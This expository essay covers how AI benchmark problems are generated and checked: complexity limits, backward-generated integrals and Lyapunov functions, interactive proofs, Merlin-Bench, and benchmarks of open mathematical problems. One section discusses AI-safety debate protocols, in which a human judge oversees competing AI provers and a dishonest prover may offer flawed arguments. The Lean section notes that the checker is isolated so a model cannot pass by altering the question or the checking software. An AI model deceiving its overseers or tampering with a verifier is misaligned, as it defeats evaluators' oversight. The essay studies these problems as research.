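The same limit applies to puzzles with exactly one solution, which benchmark makers like because they can mark answers against a single stored solution. Given any formula F and a new variable y, one can build a formula that holds either when y and all the other variables are true, or when y is false and F holds. The new formula has exactly one more solution than F, so its solution is unique only if F has none. Suppose an efficient generator produced only formulas with a unique solution and could produce all of them. Then for any unsatisfiable F, the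 random bits that make the generator output the new formula would certify that F has no solution. So if NP ≠ coNP, an efficient generator that guarantees uniqueness must miss some puzzles with a unique solution.

### Easy to check, hard to produce

Some sets are hard to generate even though a program can recognise their members quickly. Yu and colleagues give the example of a hash function that shortens strings of n + 1 bits to n bits. There are twice as many inputs as outputs, so some pairs of inputs, called collisions, must share an output. Checking a collision takes only two runs of the function. But cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can find collisions efficiently, and an efficient generator for the set of collisions would do so. The set therefore has no efficient generator if collision-resistant hash functions exist.

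Combining two requirements can cause the same problem. Suppose one generator picks two different strings x and y of equal length and prints them with the hash of x, while another prints them with the hash of y. Both are easy to write, but a generator for items that meet both descriptions would have to print two different strings with the same hash, which is a collision. Yu and colleagues proved that if collision-resistant hash functions exist, no method can always turn efficient generators for two properties into an efficient generator for both. A benchmark maker who wants puzzles with two properties may therefore have to generate puzzles with one and discard those that lack the other, which is slow if few have both.

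In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) study sets that are even harder to generate. They call a set *evasive* if an efficient generator can do little better than print members it has memorised. They prove that huge evasive sets exist and conjecture that some also have a fast membership test, but proving the conjecture would imply P ≠ NP.

Evasive sets can make a test misleading. Blanc and colleagues consider a learner that has to predict labels that can be anything inside an evasive set but are always "no" outside it. The learner would need exponentially many examples to do well on every distribution of questions. But if an efficient generator supplies both the training examples and the test, the learner can score highly by memorising the labels it has seen and answering "no" to everything else, while learning almost nothing about the set. The construction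 is artificial, but it proves that a learner can do well on every efficient generator's questions and still be unable to solve the problem in general.

### Working backward from an integral

In mathematics, the counterpart of planting is to choose an answer and then construct a question for it. Integration suits this method because differentiation, its reverse, follows fixed rules. A generator might start with x² sin x and differentiate it to get 2x sin x + x² cos x. The problem is then to integrate the second expression, and the first is the known answer. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) call this backward generation and use it to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

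"Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics" compares two ways to generate integration problems. Forward generation draws a random function and keeps it only if a computer algebra system can integrate it. Backward generation draws a random function as the answer and differentiates it to get the question. It has no such limit, but it rarely produces some simple questions. For example, the integral of x² sin x is −x² cos x + 2x sin x + 2 cos x, and a generator that picks answers at random is unlikely to pick that expression.

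Lample and Charton therefore added a third method, based on integration by parts. This rule turns the integral of x² sin x into −x² cos x plus the integral of 2x cos x. If the second integral is already in the collection, the generator gets the first one without using an algebra system. The three methods produce questions and answers of very different lengths:

| Method | Average question length (tokens) | Average answer length (tokens) |
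|---|---|---|
| Forward | 18.9 | 49.6 |
| Backward | 70.2 | 21.3 |
| Integration by parts | 17.5 | 26.4 |

These differences had a large effect on the model. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) recounts that a model trained only on forward data got just 17.2% of the backward questions right. The paper also criticises the training and test expressions for being too similar to each other.

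Lample and Charton reported that their model outperformed Mathematica and Matlab, two leading commercial mathematics programs. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whose critique Yehuda and colleagues discuss, objected that this result depended on the distribution of test questions. The questions came from the same generators as the training data and were not a fair sample of the integrals people need to solve. They also all had answers that can be written using ordinary functions. Many integrals, including that of exp(x²), have no such answer, and a general-purpose program has to handle those too.

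Davis's objection is that the comparison is unreliable because of how often each kind of question appears. This objection does not depend on NP and coNP. With no limit on length, backward generation can in principle produce every function whose integral has a simple formula, since it only has to draw that formula first.

### Training on answers to an unsolved problem

*Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) provides the best evidence that backward generation can lead beyond existing methods. It studies systems of equations that describe how several quantities change over time, such as the positions and speeds of planets. A system is stable if it stays close to equilibrium whenever it starts close enough. One way to prove stability is to find a **Lyapunov function**, which behaves rather like energy. It is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, grows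 without limit with distance from the equilibrium, and never increases as the system moves. Mathematicians have used these functions since 1892 but have no general method for finding them.

Alfarano and colleagues chose the function V first and built a system around it. For example, V could be x² + y², whose gradient, (2x, 2y), points in the direction in which V rises fastest. If the system always moves directly against the gradient, V can only fall. But a solver could then recover V by ordinary integration, so the items would be too easy.

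To make V harder to find, the generator multiplies each part of the downhill motion by a random squared function, which can't be negative. Multiplying the x part by x² and leaving the y part alone gives (−2x³, −2y). The generator then adds motion at right angles to the gradient, which doesn't change V at all. One such motion is 3x times (−y, x), or (−3xy, 3x²). The finished system is:

- rate of change of x = −2x³ − 3xy
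- rate of change of y = 3x² − 2y

Along any path, V changes at the rate −4x⁴ − 4y², which is never positive, so the generator has a proof that the system is stable. A solver is given only the two equations and has to find V or another function that proves stability.

The researchers also had to keep the question from revealing the answer. A standard way to construct the perpendicular directions would have left the length of the gradient visible in the equations, and the model could have used it to recover V. The researchers chose other directions and simplified the equations to remove such clues.

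A model trained on a million of these pairs scored nearly 100% on new ones from the same generator. It scored 73% on systems from a forward generator, which used a solver to find the Lyapunov functions. Adding 300 solver-labelled examples of a related, easier task to the training data raised this to 83%. A model that had only learned to reverse the generator behind its training data would have scored close to zero on the forward set.

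The team then tested the methods on random systems that were not built around an answer, after removing those that a simple test showed to be unstable. The table gives the percentage of the remaining systems for which each method found a valid Lyapunov function.

| Method | Polynomial, 2–3 equations | Polynomial, 2–5 equations | Non-polynomial, 2–3 equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | 1.1 | 0.7 | not applicable |
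| LyzNet, the best existing AI tool tested | 4.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Model trained on solver-labelled systems | 11.7 | 8.0 | not tested |
| Best model trained mainly on backward-generated systems | 11.8 | 10.1 | 12.7 |

The comparison with LyzNet is somewhat unfair because its designers built it to prove stability only within a limited region. The conventional solver is a better comparison for polynomial systems. It took an average of 935 seconds per system with up to five equations, while the new models took about 14 seconds to propose 50 answers and check them.

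These results are not due to backward generation alone. On the smaller polynomial systems, a model trained on solver-labelled examples did almost as well as one trained on backward-generated examples, and it found about ten times as many Lyapunov functions as the conventional solver. So a model can learn to solve harder problems than the solver can, even though the solver must be able to solve every training example it labels. The advantage of backward generation is clearest for non-polynomial systems, where no solver could have provided the training answers.

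A success rate of 12.7% may be better than it looks, because many of the random systems are probably unstable and have no Lyapunov function to find, though nobody can tell how many. The successes are certain for polynomial systems, because the verifier proves the required inequalities algebraically. For other systems, it checks the inequalities numerically or proves them only within a chosen region around the equilibrium.

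Alfarano and colleagues then used the verified answers as new training data. After they added 1,000 of the model's own solutions to polynomial systems, its success rate on new systems with up to five equations rose from 9.6% to 11.9%. The model had generated these solutions and the verifier had confirmed them, so none came from a solver or a planted answer.

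## Can a verifier check answers it could not have found?

The verifier in the Lyapunov experiments could confirm functions that no solver had found, because a Lyapunov function is a certificate. Many claims that no solution exists have no known short certificate, but a verifier can still check some of them if it can use randomness and question whoever makes the claim.

### Telling two graphs apart

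Two networks, or graphs, are non-isomorphic if no renumbering of the points turns one into the other. A renumbering that does so disproves a claim that two graphs are non-isomorphic, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every pair for which the claim is true.

For example, one graph could be a ring of six points and the other two separate triangles. Both have six points and six links, and every point has two neighbours, so simple counts don't distinguish them. The *prover*, who makes the claim, can convince a much weaker verifier in repeated rounds:

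1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It renumbers the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. The verifier compares the answer with the coin.

If the graphs differ in structure, a capable prover is right every time, in this case by checking whether the points form one ring or two. If the graphs have the same structure, scrambled copies of the two are indistinguishable, so even a prover with unlimited computing power is right only half the time. A cheating prover passes all 23 rounds with probability 1/2²³, or about one in eight million.

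The verifier can check the claim that the two graphs differ without working it out itself. Its coin flips must stay secret, though, because a prover who saw them could pass the check by repeating them back. Outsiders also can't rely on a log of the session as proof, because anyone could invent both the flips and the answers.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of an **interactive proof**. Completeness requires that some prover can get the verifier to accept any true statement with high probability. Soundness requires that no prover, however powerful, can get the verifier to accept a false statement more than a third of the time. Repeating the protocol makes the chance of error as small as desired.

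Graph non-isomorphism is a good illustration but may not be a very hard problem. László Babai's 2016 algorithm, cited in *An algorithmic construction of Nullstellensatz certificates for graph automorphism groups* (2026), determines in quasipolynomial time whether any two graphs are isomorphic. Quasipolynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

### Checking a total without adding it up

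Interactive proofs also work for many problems that don't involve graphs. The class **PSPACE** contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes both NP and coNP, because a program can try every possible certificate in turn, reusing the same memory. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, a result usually written IP = PSPACE. A prover can therefore convince a verifier that a formula has no solution, even if no short proof of this exists.

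The main tool is the *sum-check protocol*, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in the same year. It can verify how many solutions a formula has. Take the single clause "a or b", which three of the four assignments satisfy. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression f(a, b) = a + b − ab equals 1 for those three and 0 for the other, so adding it up over all four gives the number of solutions. A prover can justify the total of 3 as follows:

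1. The prover adds up f over both values of b, leaves a as a variable, and sends the result, a + 1. The verifier checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 5, where a + 1 equals 6. The prover must now show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 6.
3. The prover sends f(5, b), which is 5 − 4b. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, and these do add up to 6.
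4. The verifier picks a random b, say 7, and gets −23 from the prover's expression. It then works out f(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 for itself, gets −23 again, and accepts.

A prover who claimed four solutions would need a different expression in step 1, such as 2a + 1, whose values add up to 4. This false expression equals the true one, a + 1, only at a = 0. At a = 5 it gives 11 instead of 6, so the prover must then defend another false total. Unless the verifier happens to pick a point where the false and true expressions agree, the error remains until the last step, where the verifier finds it by computing f directly.

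With two variables, the protocol takes more work than counting. With 400 variables, counting would require adding 2⁴⁰⁰ terms, while the protocol takes 400 short rounds. Shu and colleagues use a version of that size, with arithmetic modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. Its verifier accepts a false total less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

An honest prover still has to compute those sums, which can take exponential time unless the expression has helpful structure. OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which means that some sums have no shortcut in ordinary arithmetic. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* gives the example of the permanent of a matrix, which looks much like the easily computed determinant. Nobody has ruled out a fast method that doesn't rely on such arithmetic.

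In principle, a verifier in 2003 could have questioned a prover about Helsgaun's route through Sweden and become convinced that no shorter route existed. But no computer could have acted as the prover, because the standard protocol would have required it to compute sums with far too many terms.

### Adding an opponent

These protocols need an exact definition of a right answer. The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativize, which means it can fail when the computation can consult an oracle, a black box such as a person's judgement.

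A second prover can solve this problem. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In theory this lets the judge settle any problem in PSPACE, but the honest side might need exponential time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side does close to the same amount of work as the original computation.

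In one protocol, prover A writes out every step of a computation and prover B challenges one step as wrong. The verifier checks only that step, and consults a person if the step involves a judgement. If A's final answer is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and an honest B can find it by redoing the computation. If every step is right, B has no error to point to. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the computation.

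Human judgements vary, so another version uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. When A leaves out a study as flawed, it must estimate how likely a person is to agree. If A's estimate is 3/4 and B objects, human raters judge that study, and A wins if roughly three-quarters of them agree that it is flawed.

This version assumes that small errors in the estimates don't add up to a different conclusion. A number K measures how sensitive the result is to these errors. The human effort grows with K², regardless of the computation's length, but it can still be enormous. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers to the disputed question, although a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants.

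The protocols also assume that the solution comes with an argument a person could check in full, given enough time, and that the provers can predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations, along with the possibility that the human judgements are wrong. Without a checkable argument, a dishonest prover may be able to quickly produce a flawed argument that an honest prover would need exponential time to refute.

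Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful. Requiring equal ability is too strong for the doubly-efficient protocols, where an honest prover with limited computing power can beat an opponent with unlimited power. The objection about truthfulness still holds, because the theorems don't show how to obtain an honest prover.

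Chen and colleagues' method needs only one prover when the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small fraction of the black box's answers change. The verifier can then check a random sample of the answers. If the prover had falsified 1% of them, 300 random checks would find a false one 95% of the time. But Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no single-prover method works for every computation of this kind. If the result depends on whether an odd number of 10,000 raters said "yes", a single false answer reverses it, so the verifier has to check them all.

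### Where the protocols stop

IP = PSPACE also sets an upper limit, since a problem outside PSPACE has no interactive proof with a single prover. If the verifier can question separate copies of the debaters that cannot communicate with each other, it can also check answers to problems whose certificates are exponentially long.

No verifier can confirm every correct answer to an undecidable problem, such as whether a given program eventually stops. If the program does stop, a verifier can confirm this by running it, although there is no general way to tell how long that will take. If it runs forever, there may be a proof of this, but no sound system of computer-checkable proofs covers every such program. A benchmark could therefore include only the cases that have proofs.

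For other questions, such as whether a new law will have its intended effects, nobody has a certificate or a protocol, and people may not even agree on what counts as a right answer.

### Merlin-Bench

Shu and colleagues turned interactive proofs into a benchmark, Merlin-Bench, in November 2026. In these proofs, the prover is usually called Merlin and the verifier Arthur. An AI agent plays Merlin and has ten minutes and one attempt to convince a program that plays Arthur. The agent can write and run code.

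The benchmark has 100 cases in 15 families, which form three tiers:

- **Tier 1** has 36 cases from six NP problems, and the agent submits a single certificate.
- **Tier 2** has 40 cases from six families with interactive protocols, including sum-check and graph non-isomorphism.
- **Tier 3** has 24 cases that use existing proof checkers: Lean for mathematics, Dafny for software and DRAT for formulas with no solution.

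The simplest graph case uses two graphs, a prism and a Möbius ladder. The prism is two rings of equal odd size, with each point linked to its counterpart on the other ring. The Möbius ladder is a single ring with each point also linked to the one opposite. Both have between 1,402 and 2,002 points, and every point has three neighbours. A program can colour the ladder with two colours so that linked points always differ, but it can't do this for the prism, because each of the prism's rings has an odd number of points. An agent that thinks of this test can identify any scrambled copy at once.

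Arthur sends 24 scrambled graphs together, and the agent must identify all of them. Guessing succeeds about once in 17 million attempts. Even an agent that was right 90% of the time on each graph would pass only 8% of sessions.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best model, passing an average of 62.0 out of 100 cases over three runs. The less capable GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 41.3. The table gives the number of cases each model passed in a single run. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports that OpenAI released Sol in July 2026 together with its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about graphs.

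| Model | Tier 1 (of 36) | Tier 2 (of 40) | Tier 3 (of 24) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
| GLM 5.3 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
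| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

These scores also depend on the agent software used with the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 36 cases with DeepSeek's own software but 32 with OpenAI's Codex.

Shu and colleagues examined why Sol and Terra failed Tier 2 cases. Sol failed 16, and in half of those it had found a suitable method but did not complete the proof. Terra failed 31 and had a suitable method in only seven. Practical mistakes, such as sending badly formed messages or losing track of the exchange, also affected seven of Sol's 40 runs and 18 of Terra's, so a Tier 2 score reflects careful record-keeping as well as mathematics.

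Giving Terra different kinds of hints separated the two kinds of difficulty. Terra passed nine of the 40 cases without help and 14 with practical advice, such as saving Arthur's messages and leaving time to submit. With general mathematical directions, it still passed nine, although it chose a suitable method more often. It passed 22 when the hint described how the instance had been built and suggested a strategy.

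Removing code also reduced the number of Tier 1 cases the models passed, from 12 of 18 to two for Sol and from 10 to two for Terra. With code, Sol, Terra and the smaller Luna each solved at least 17 of 18 cases from easier problems that have standard polynomial-time algorithms.

### A supply limited by its makers

Shu and colleagues write that interactive proofs raise the complexity of their problems to PSPACE, but PSPACE describes what a verifier can check, and it includes every easy problem. In one Tier 2 family, the task is to find the output of an arithmetic circuit, which a program can calculate directly. In another, the task is to decide whether a formula with alternating "for every" and "there exists" conditions is true. This problem is as hard as any in PSPACE in the worst case, but the benchmark doesn't use worst cases.

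To make a case, an AI agent searches the literature for a special structure that makes the problem easy. In satisfiability, for example, the structure might be a limit of two variables per clause, which allows a fast algorithm. The agent then writes a generator for instances with that structure and a reference algorithm that solves them, and both stay hidden from the models under test. GPT-5.6 Sol must finish the case within ten minutes when given the structure and the reference solution, and at least one weaker model must fail without them. People then review the case. The whole set took four or five days to make.

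These rules exclude impossible and trivial cases, but they also limit how hard a case can be. Each generator samples from a version of the problem that a known polynomial-time algorithm can solve, so this method stays within P, although the theorem by Yehuda and colleagues allows generators with correct labels to go as far as NP ∩ coNP. The verifier could check answers to much harder questions, but the benchmark's makers cannot certify that such questions are fair.

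The selection rules also favour Sol. Sol had already completed every case with help, so it could carry out a solution to each one once it knew it. This was not guaranteed for the other models, and the second rule selects for cases that weaker models fail. These rules may explain part of the gap between Sol and the other models.

New random seeds scramble an instance but don't change its structure, and the paper's appendices describe the constructions. A future model that learned these constructions in training would already have much the same information that the most detailed hint provides, and that hint more than doubled Terra's Tier 2 score. To keep the benchmark hard for such models, its makers would have to continue finding new structures.

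Shu and colleagues propose a way round the limit that doesn't require anyone to know the answer in advance, but they haven't used it to produce any scores. An agent would get two sessions on the same question, one to prove that the answer is "yes" and one to prove that it is "no", and it would earn credit if exactly one session succeeded. Their example is Conway's 99-graph problem, which asks whether 99 points can be linked so that every two linked points have exactly one common neighbour and every two unlinked points have exactly two.

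A "yes" would be easy to check, since the agent could submit the graph. A "no" would be harder, because the protocol for such formulas requires the honest prover to supply sums at random numbers, and knowing that no such graph exists doesn't provide them. A model with a short mathematical proof could therefore fail the session, even though a formal proof checker such as Lean would accept the proof.

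### Is checking easier than solving for a model?

Arthur needs little ability, mainly because the protocol specifies what he has to check. A language model reading a proof in ordinary prose has no such protocol. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models find mistakes in this setting. They collected 80 recent mathematics competition problems and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They judged 1,080 correct and 780 incorrect, counting a step as incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake.

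The team then asked 29 models to mark the same steps and scored them on balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones. A model that approved every step would score 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 70.6% and Llama 3.3 70B 54.3%. The weakest models approved nearly every step.

Pandit and colleagues also compared checking with solving. For each problem, they measured the share of a model's own steps that were correct and the share it judged correctly. The second share was higher for almost every problem, which they interpret as a sign that checking tends to be easier. But a model needs little checking ability to get this result. If it approved every step, the two shares would be equal, and rejecting just one incorrect step while still approving all the correct ones would make the second share higher.

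Pandit and colleagues' other results suggest that checking a prose proof takes much of the ability needed to write one. The models' ranking as checkers roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, and the researchers suggest that some solving ability may be a prerequisite for checking. Longer reasoning helped, raising the open model gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6 on a stricter version of the score. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models check proofs.

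### How hard did the evaluator look?

An interactive proof is sound against every prover, but no benchmark offers a similar guarantee about ability. In *Pseudointelligence*, Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) argue that claiming a model has an ability means little without specifying who tested the model and with what resources. They borrow the idea from pseudorandomness, where a coin toss is random enough for an opponent watching with the naked eye, but not for one with sensors and a computer fast enough to predict the result.

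In their framework, a capability μ is an ideal source of acceptable answers. An evaluator e questions either the model g or the ideal source, without knowing which, and then accepts or rejects it. Each question may depend on earlier answers. The evaluator fails to tell them apart, within a tolerance ε, if

|Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ]| ≤ ε.

The model and the evaluator each learn from their own examples of the capability. Murty and colleagues call a method of training models *pseudointelligent* if, for every capability in a stated class, the trained evaluator will probably fail to distinguish the trained model from the ideal. Whether a method qualifies depends on how many examples and how much computing power each side used, and on how many questions the evaluator could ask.

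If a model gets 1% of items wrong and an evaluator rejects it at the first mistake, the model will pass a test of 50 random questions about 60% of the time, but a test of 500 less than 1% of the time. An evaluator that knew which items the model struggled with might need only one question. Murty and colleagues conclude that developers who spend more on a model should also spend more on testing it, but they leave proving how much more for later work.

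The framework also rules out an evaluator that accepts whatever answer the model itself would give, because the model would always pass. Murty and colleagues therefore require the evaluator to learn from separate examples, even when it uses the same training method as the model.

On this view, when an agent passes a Merlin-Bench graph session, the protocol gives strong evidence that the two graphs in that session differ, whatever the agent's methods or computing power. The benchmark gives much weaker evidence that the agent can tell graphs apart in general, because it tests only seven kinds of graph pair under a ten-minute limit.

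## What can be measured on problems nobody has solved?

Merlin-Bench proposed Conway's 99-graph problem, which has no known answer, as a future test. Several other benchmarks already consist mostly of unsolved problems. Some require an object that a program can test, such as a formula or an arrangement of numbers, while others require a formal proof that a program can check step by step.

AI systems have solved many open problems in public, but the announcements are hard to turn into a measurement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes and not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. A fixed list of problems supplies the total needed to calculate a success rate, which the research organisation Epoch AI calls a "denominator" in *About FrontierMath*.

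OpenAI gave a denominator when it released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9%, and that OpenAI describes 63% of those as full solutions. But these figures cover only one model, so they can't show how it compares with others.

### Asking for an object

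*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems. AI agents searched the research literature for candidates, and human experts narrowed down the list. Ten have known answers and are used for calibration. The other 103 were open when the team collected them.

In most of the problems, the task is to find an exact formula for a number that mathematicians know only as a decimal. One such number, from a calculation in physics, begins 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro found the formula Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. The verifier evaluates the formula and accepts it if it agrees with a reference value to 20 digits, or to all the reference's digits if it has fewer. The prompt shows at most five significant figures, which makes it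 harder to adjust a formula until it fits.

Other problems require a better result than the best published one. One such problem is to find seven rows of six whole numbers, each row starting from 0, such that no difference between two numbers in the same row occurs twice anywhere. The largest number in the best published arrangement is 112, so the model must find an arrangement with a largest number of 111 or less. The rows contain 105 differences in total, so the largest number cannot be below 105, but 111 may also be impossible.

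The remaining type asks for an object that nobody has found. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid in which each of the ten digits appears once in every row and column. Two of them are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 ordered pairs of digits once. The task is to find three squares that are all orthogonal to one another, and nobody knows whether they exist.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the models tested, solving 13 of 113 problems (11.5%). Seven of the 13 were calibration problems, so it solved 6 of the 103 open ones (5.8%). GPT-5.4 Pro also found three of those six results: the formula above and two improved bounds. The three that only Sol found are also formulas. Specialists checked all six.

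Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50 problems and stricter entry conditions. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board sorted them into four tiers, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Even the lowest tier is for problems at least ten years old that two independent teams have worked on. Epoch AI runs each model four times on every problem, with up to a million tokens of output per attempt.

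Each problem has its own verifier. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns filled with +1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A program checks a candidate by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes moments. In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally marked this problem as solved by AI after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude.

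A verifier can confirm that a matrix is correct, but it can't determine who deserves credit for finding it. That same month, a team using AI solved another of the problems, about a symmetry group called M₂₃. One member said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning, so Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. By September, Epoch AI had seen enough such cases to add a "human + AI" label.

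### What a checkable object leaves out

Adamczewski and Bloom raise four objections to benchmarks of this kind. Their criticism applies to both HorizonMath and the benchmark from Epoch AI, where Adamczewski works.

Most research questions can't be answered by producing an object that a program can check. For example, the first problem on the website that collects Paul Erdős's questions concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. One such set is 1, 2, 4, 8, and another is 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest member must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. A program can check any particular set, but no single set can answer the question. To show that the answer is no, someone would have to prove that for every fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest member is less than that fraction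 of 2ⁿ.

The Riemann hypothesis is an example of what object-checking benchmarks exclude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with internal Claude models on November 20, 2026. An object-checking benchmark could only have asked for a counterexample, a task Epoch AI had said it left out because mathematicians did not expect a counterexample to exist.

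Adamczewski and Bloom's second objection is that passing a numerical check is evidence, not proof. The number e^(π√163) differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than one part in 10²⁹, so a comparison to 20 significant figures would wrongly treat them as equal. Such coincidences are rare, and Wang and colleagues call a matching formula a strong conjecture. The objection doesn't apply to their improved bounds and new constructions, which a program checks exactly.

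Verifiers can also be wrong. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions. HorizonMath's numerical check can instead accept answers it shouldn't, since a program can reach the right number by brute calculation without an exact formula. Wang and colleagues use a language model to reject such answers. When GPT-5.6 Sol was run in OpenAI's Codex software, this filter rejected 50 answers that had matched numerically, and only 10 counted as solved. The reported score therefore depends heavily on another model's judgement.

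The fourth objection is that a program can confirm a set of Latin squares but can't confirm that none exists. Epoch AI estimates, from very rough guesses about each problem, that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution that its verifiers could accept. Suppose a model solved 15 of the 50 problems, a score of 30%. If 10% are unsolvable, it has solved 15 of the 45 solvable problems, or 33%, and if 40% are unsolvable, 15 of 30, or 50%. The highest possible score would be between 60% and 90%, and a model could reach it without anyone knowing it was the maximum. The ranking of models would stay the same, because the unsolvable problems lower every score in the same proportion.

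For some questions, even an answer that passes every test may be worthless. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) presents qtBench, a set of 29 open problems about finding simple rules behind known polynomials. In the paper's introductory example, the polynomial is 1 + 2q + q² + q³ and the objects are five paths on a small grid. The rule must give one path the number 0, two paths the number 1, one path 2 and one path 3, and it must also work for larger grids. Counting the squares between a path and the diagonal does this. However, sorting the paths into groups of the right sizes and assigning the numbers arbitrarily would also match the polynomial perfectly, without explaining anything.

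Cainelli and colleagues found no formal test that separates a natural rule from an arbitrary one. They use a language model to screen the answers and leave the final decision to mathematicians. A formal proof that the numbers always match wouldn't show that a rule is natural, because an arbitrary assignment matches too.

### Asking for a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A benchmark can therefore state an open conjecture in Lean and accept any proof that the kernel passes, even though the benchmark's makers don't know how to prove the conjecture.

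The benchmarks described here accept a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is as usable as a true one. This mostly solves the problem of unsolvable items, but a few may remain because some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms. The makers keep the checker in a separate environment and compare every submission with their own copy of the statement, so that a model cannot pass by changing the question or the checking software.

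*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work that records sequences such as the primes. Another team had collected 2,649 open conjectures from the encyclopedia and asked Google's Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting but not famous. Gemini also translated them into Lean, and technical problems ruled out eight.

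With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492, or 30%. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Adamczewski gave the models only a command line, a text editor and a tool that reported the remaining budget. AlphaProof Nexus, a much more elaborate system built by the team that collected the conjectures, had resolved 9% at a similar cost per solution.

Claude Fable 5 scored 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43% on a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a limit of $200. The sampling error is about five percentage points, so the two models are effectively tied. Scores rose by roughly ten points for each tenfold increase in spending. On that trend, the larger budget would account for about six of the 14 points between 30% and 44%, and the newer models and the choice of subset would have to account for the rest.

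These conjectures were open, but few people had tried to solve them. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the sequence's entry lists no links or references.

FrontierMath Erdős uses the same format with much harder problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He included a problem only if its solver could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal. A few items overlap. For example, mathematicians know that it takes five, six or seven colours to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. The benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number, so a proof that the answer is six would resolve all three.

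Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also disproved Erdős's first problem during this run, but the solution didn't count because it cost $405 at the model's final prices.

Fable 5 and Sol scored 44% and 43% on one set of open conjectures, but both scored zero on another set despite a larger budget. A success rate on "open problems" therefore means very little without a description of how the problems were selected.

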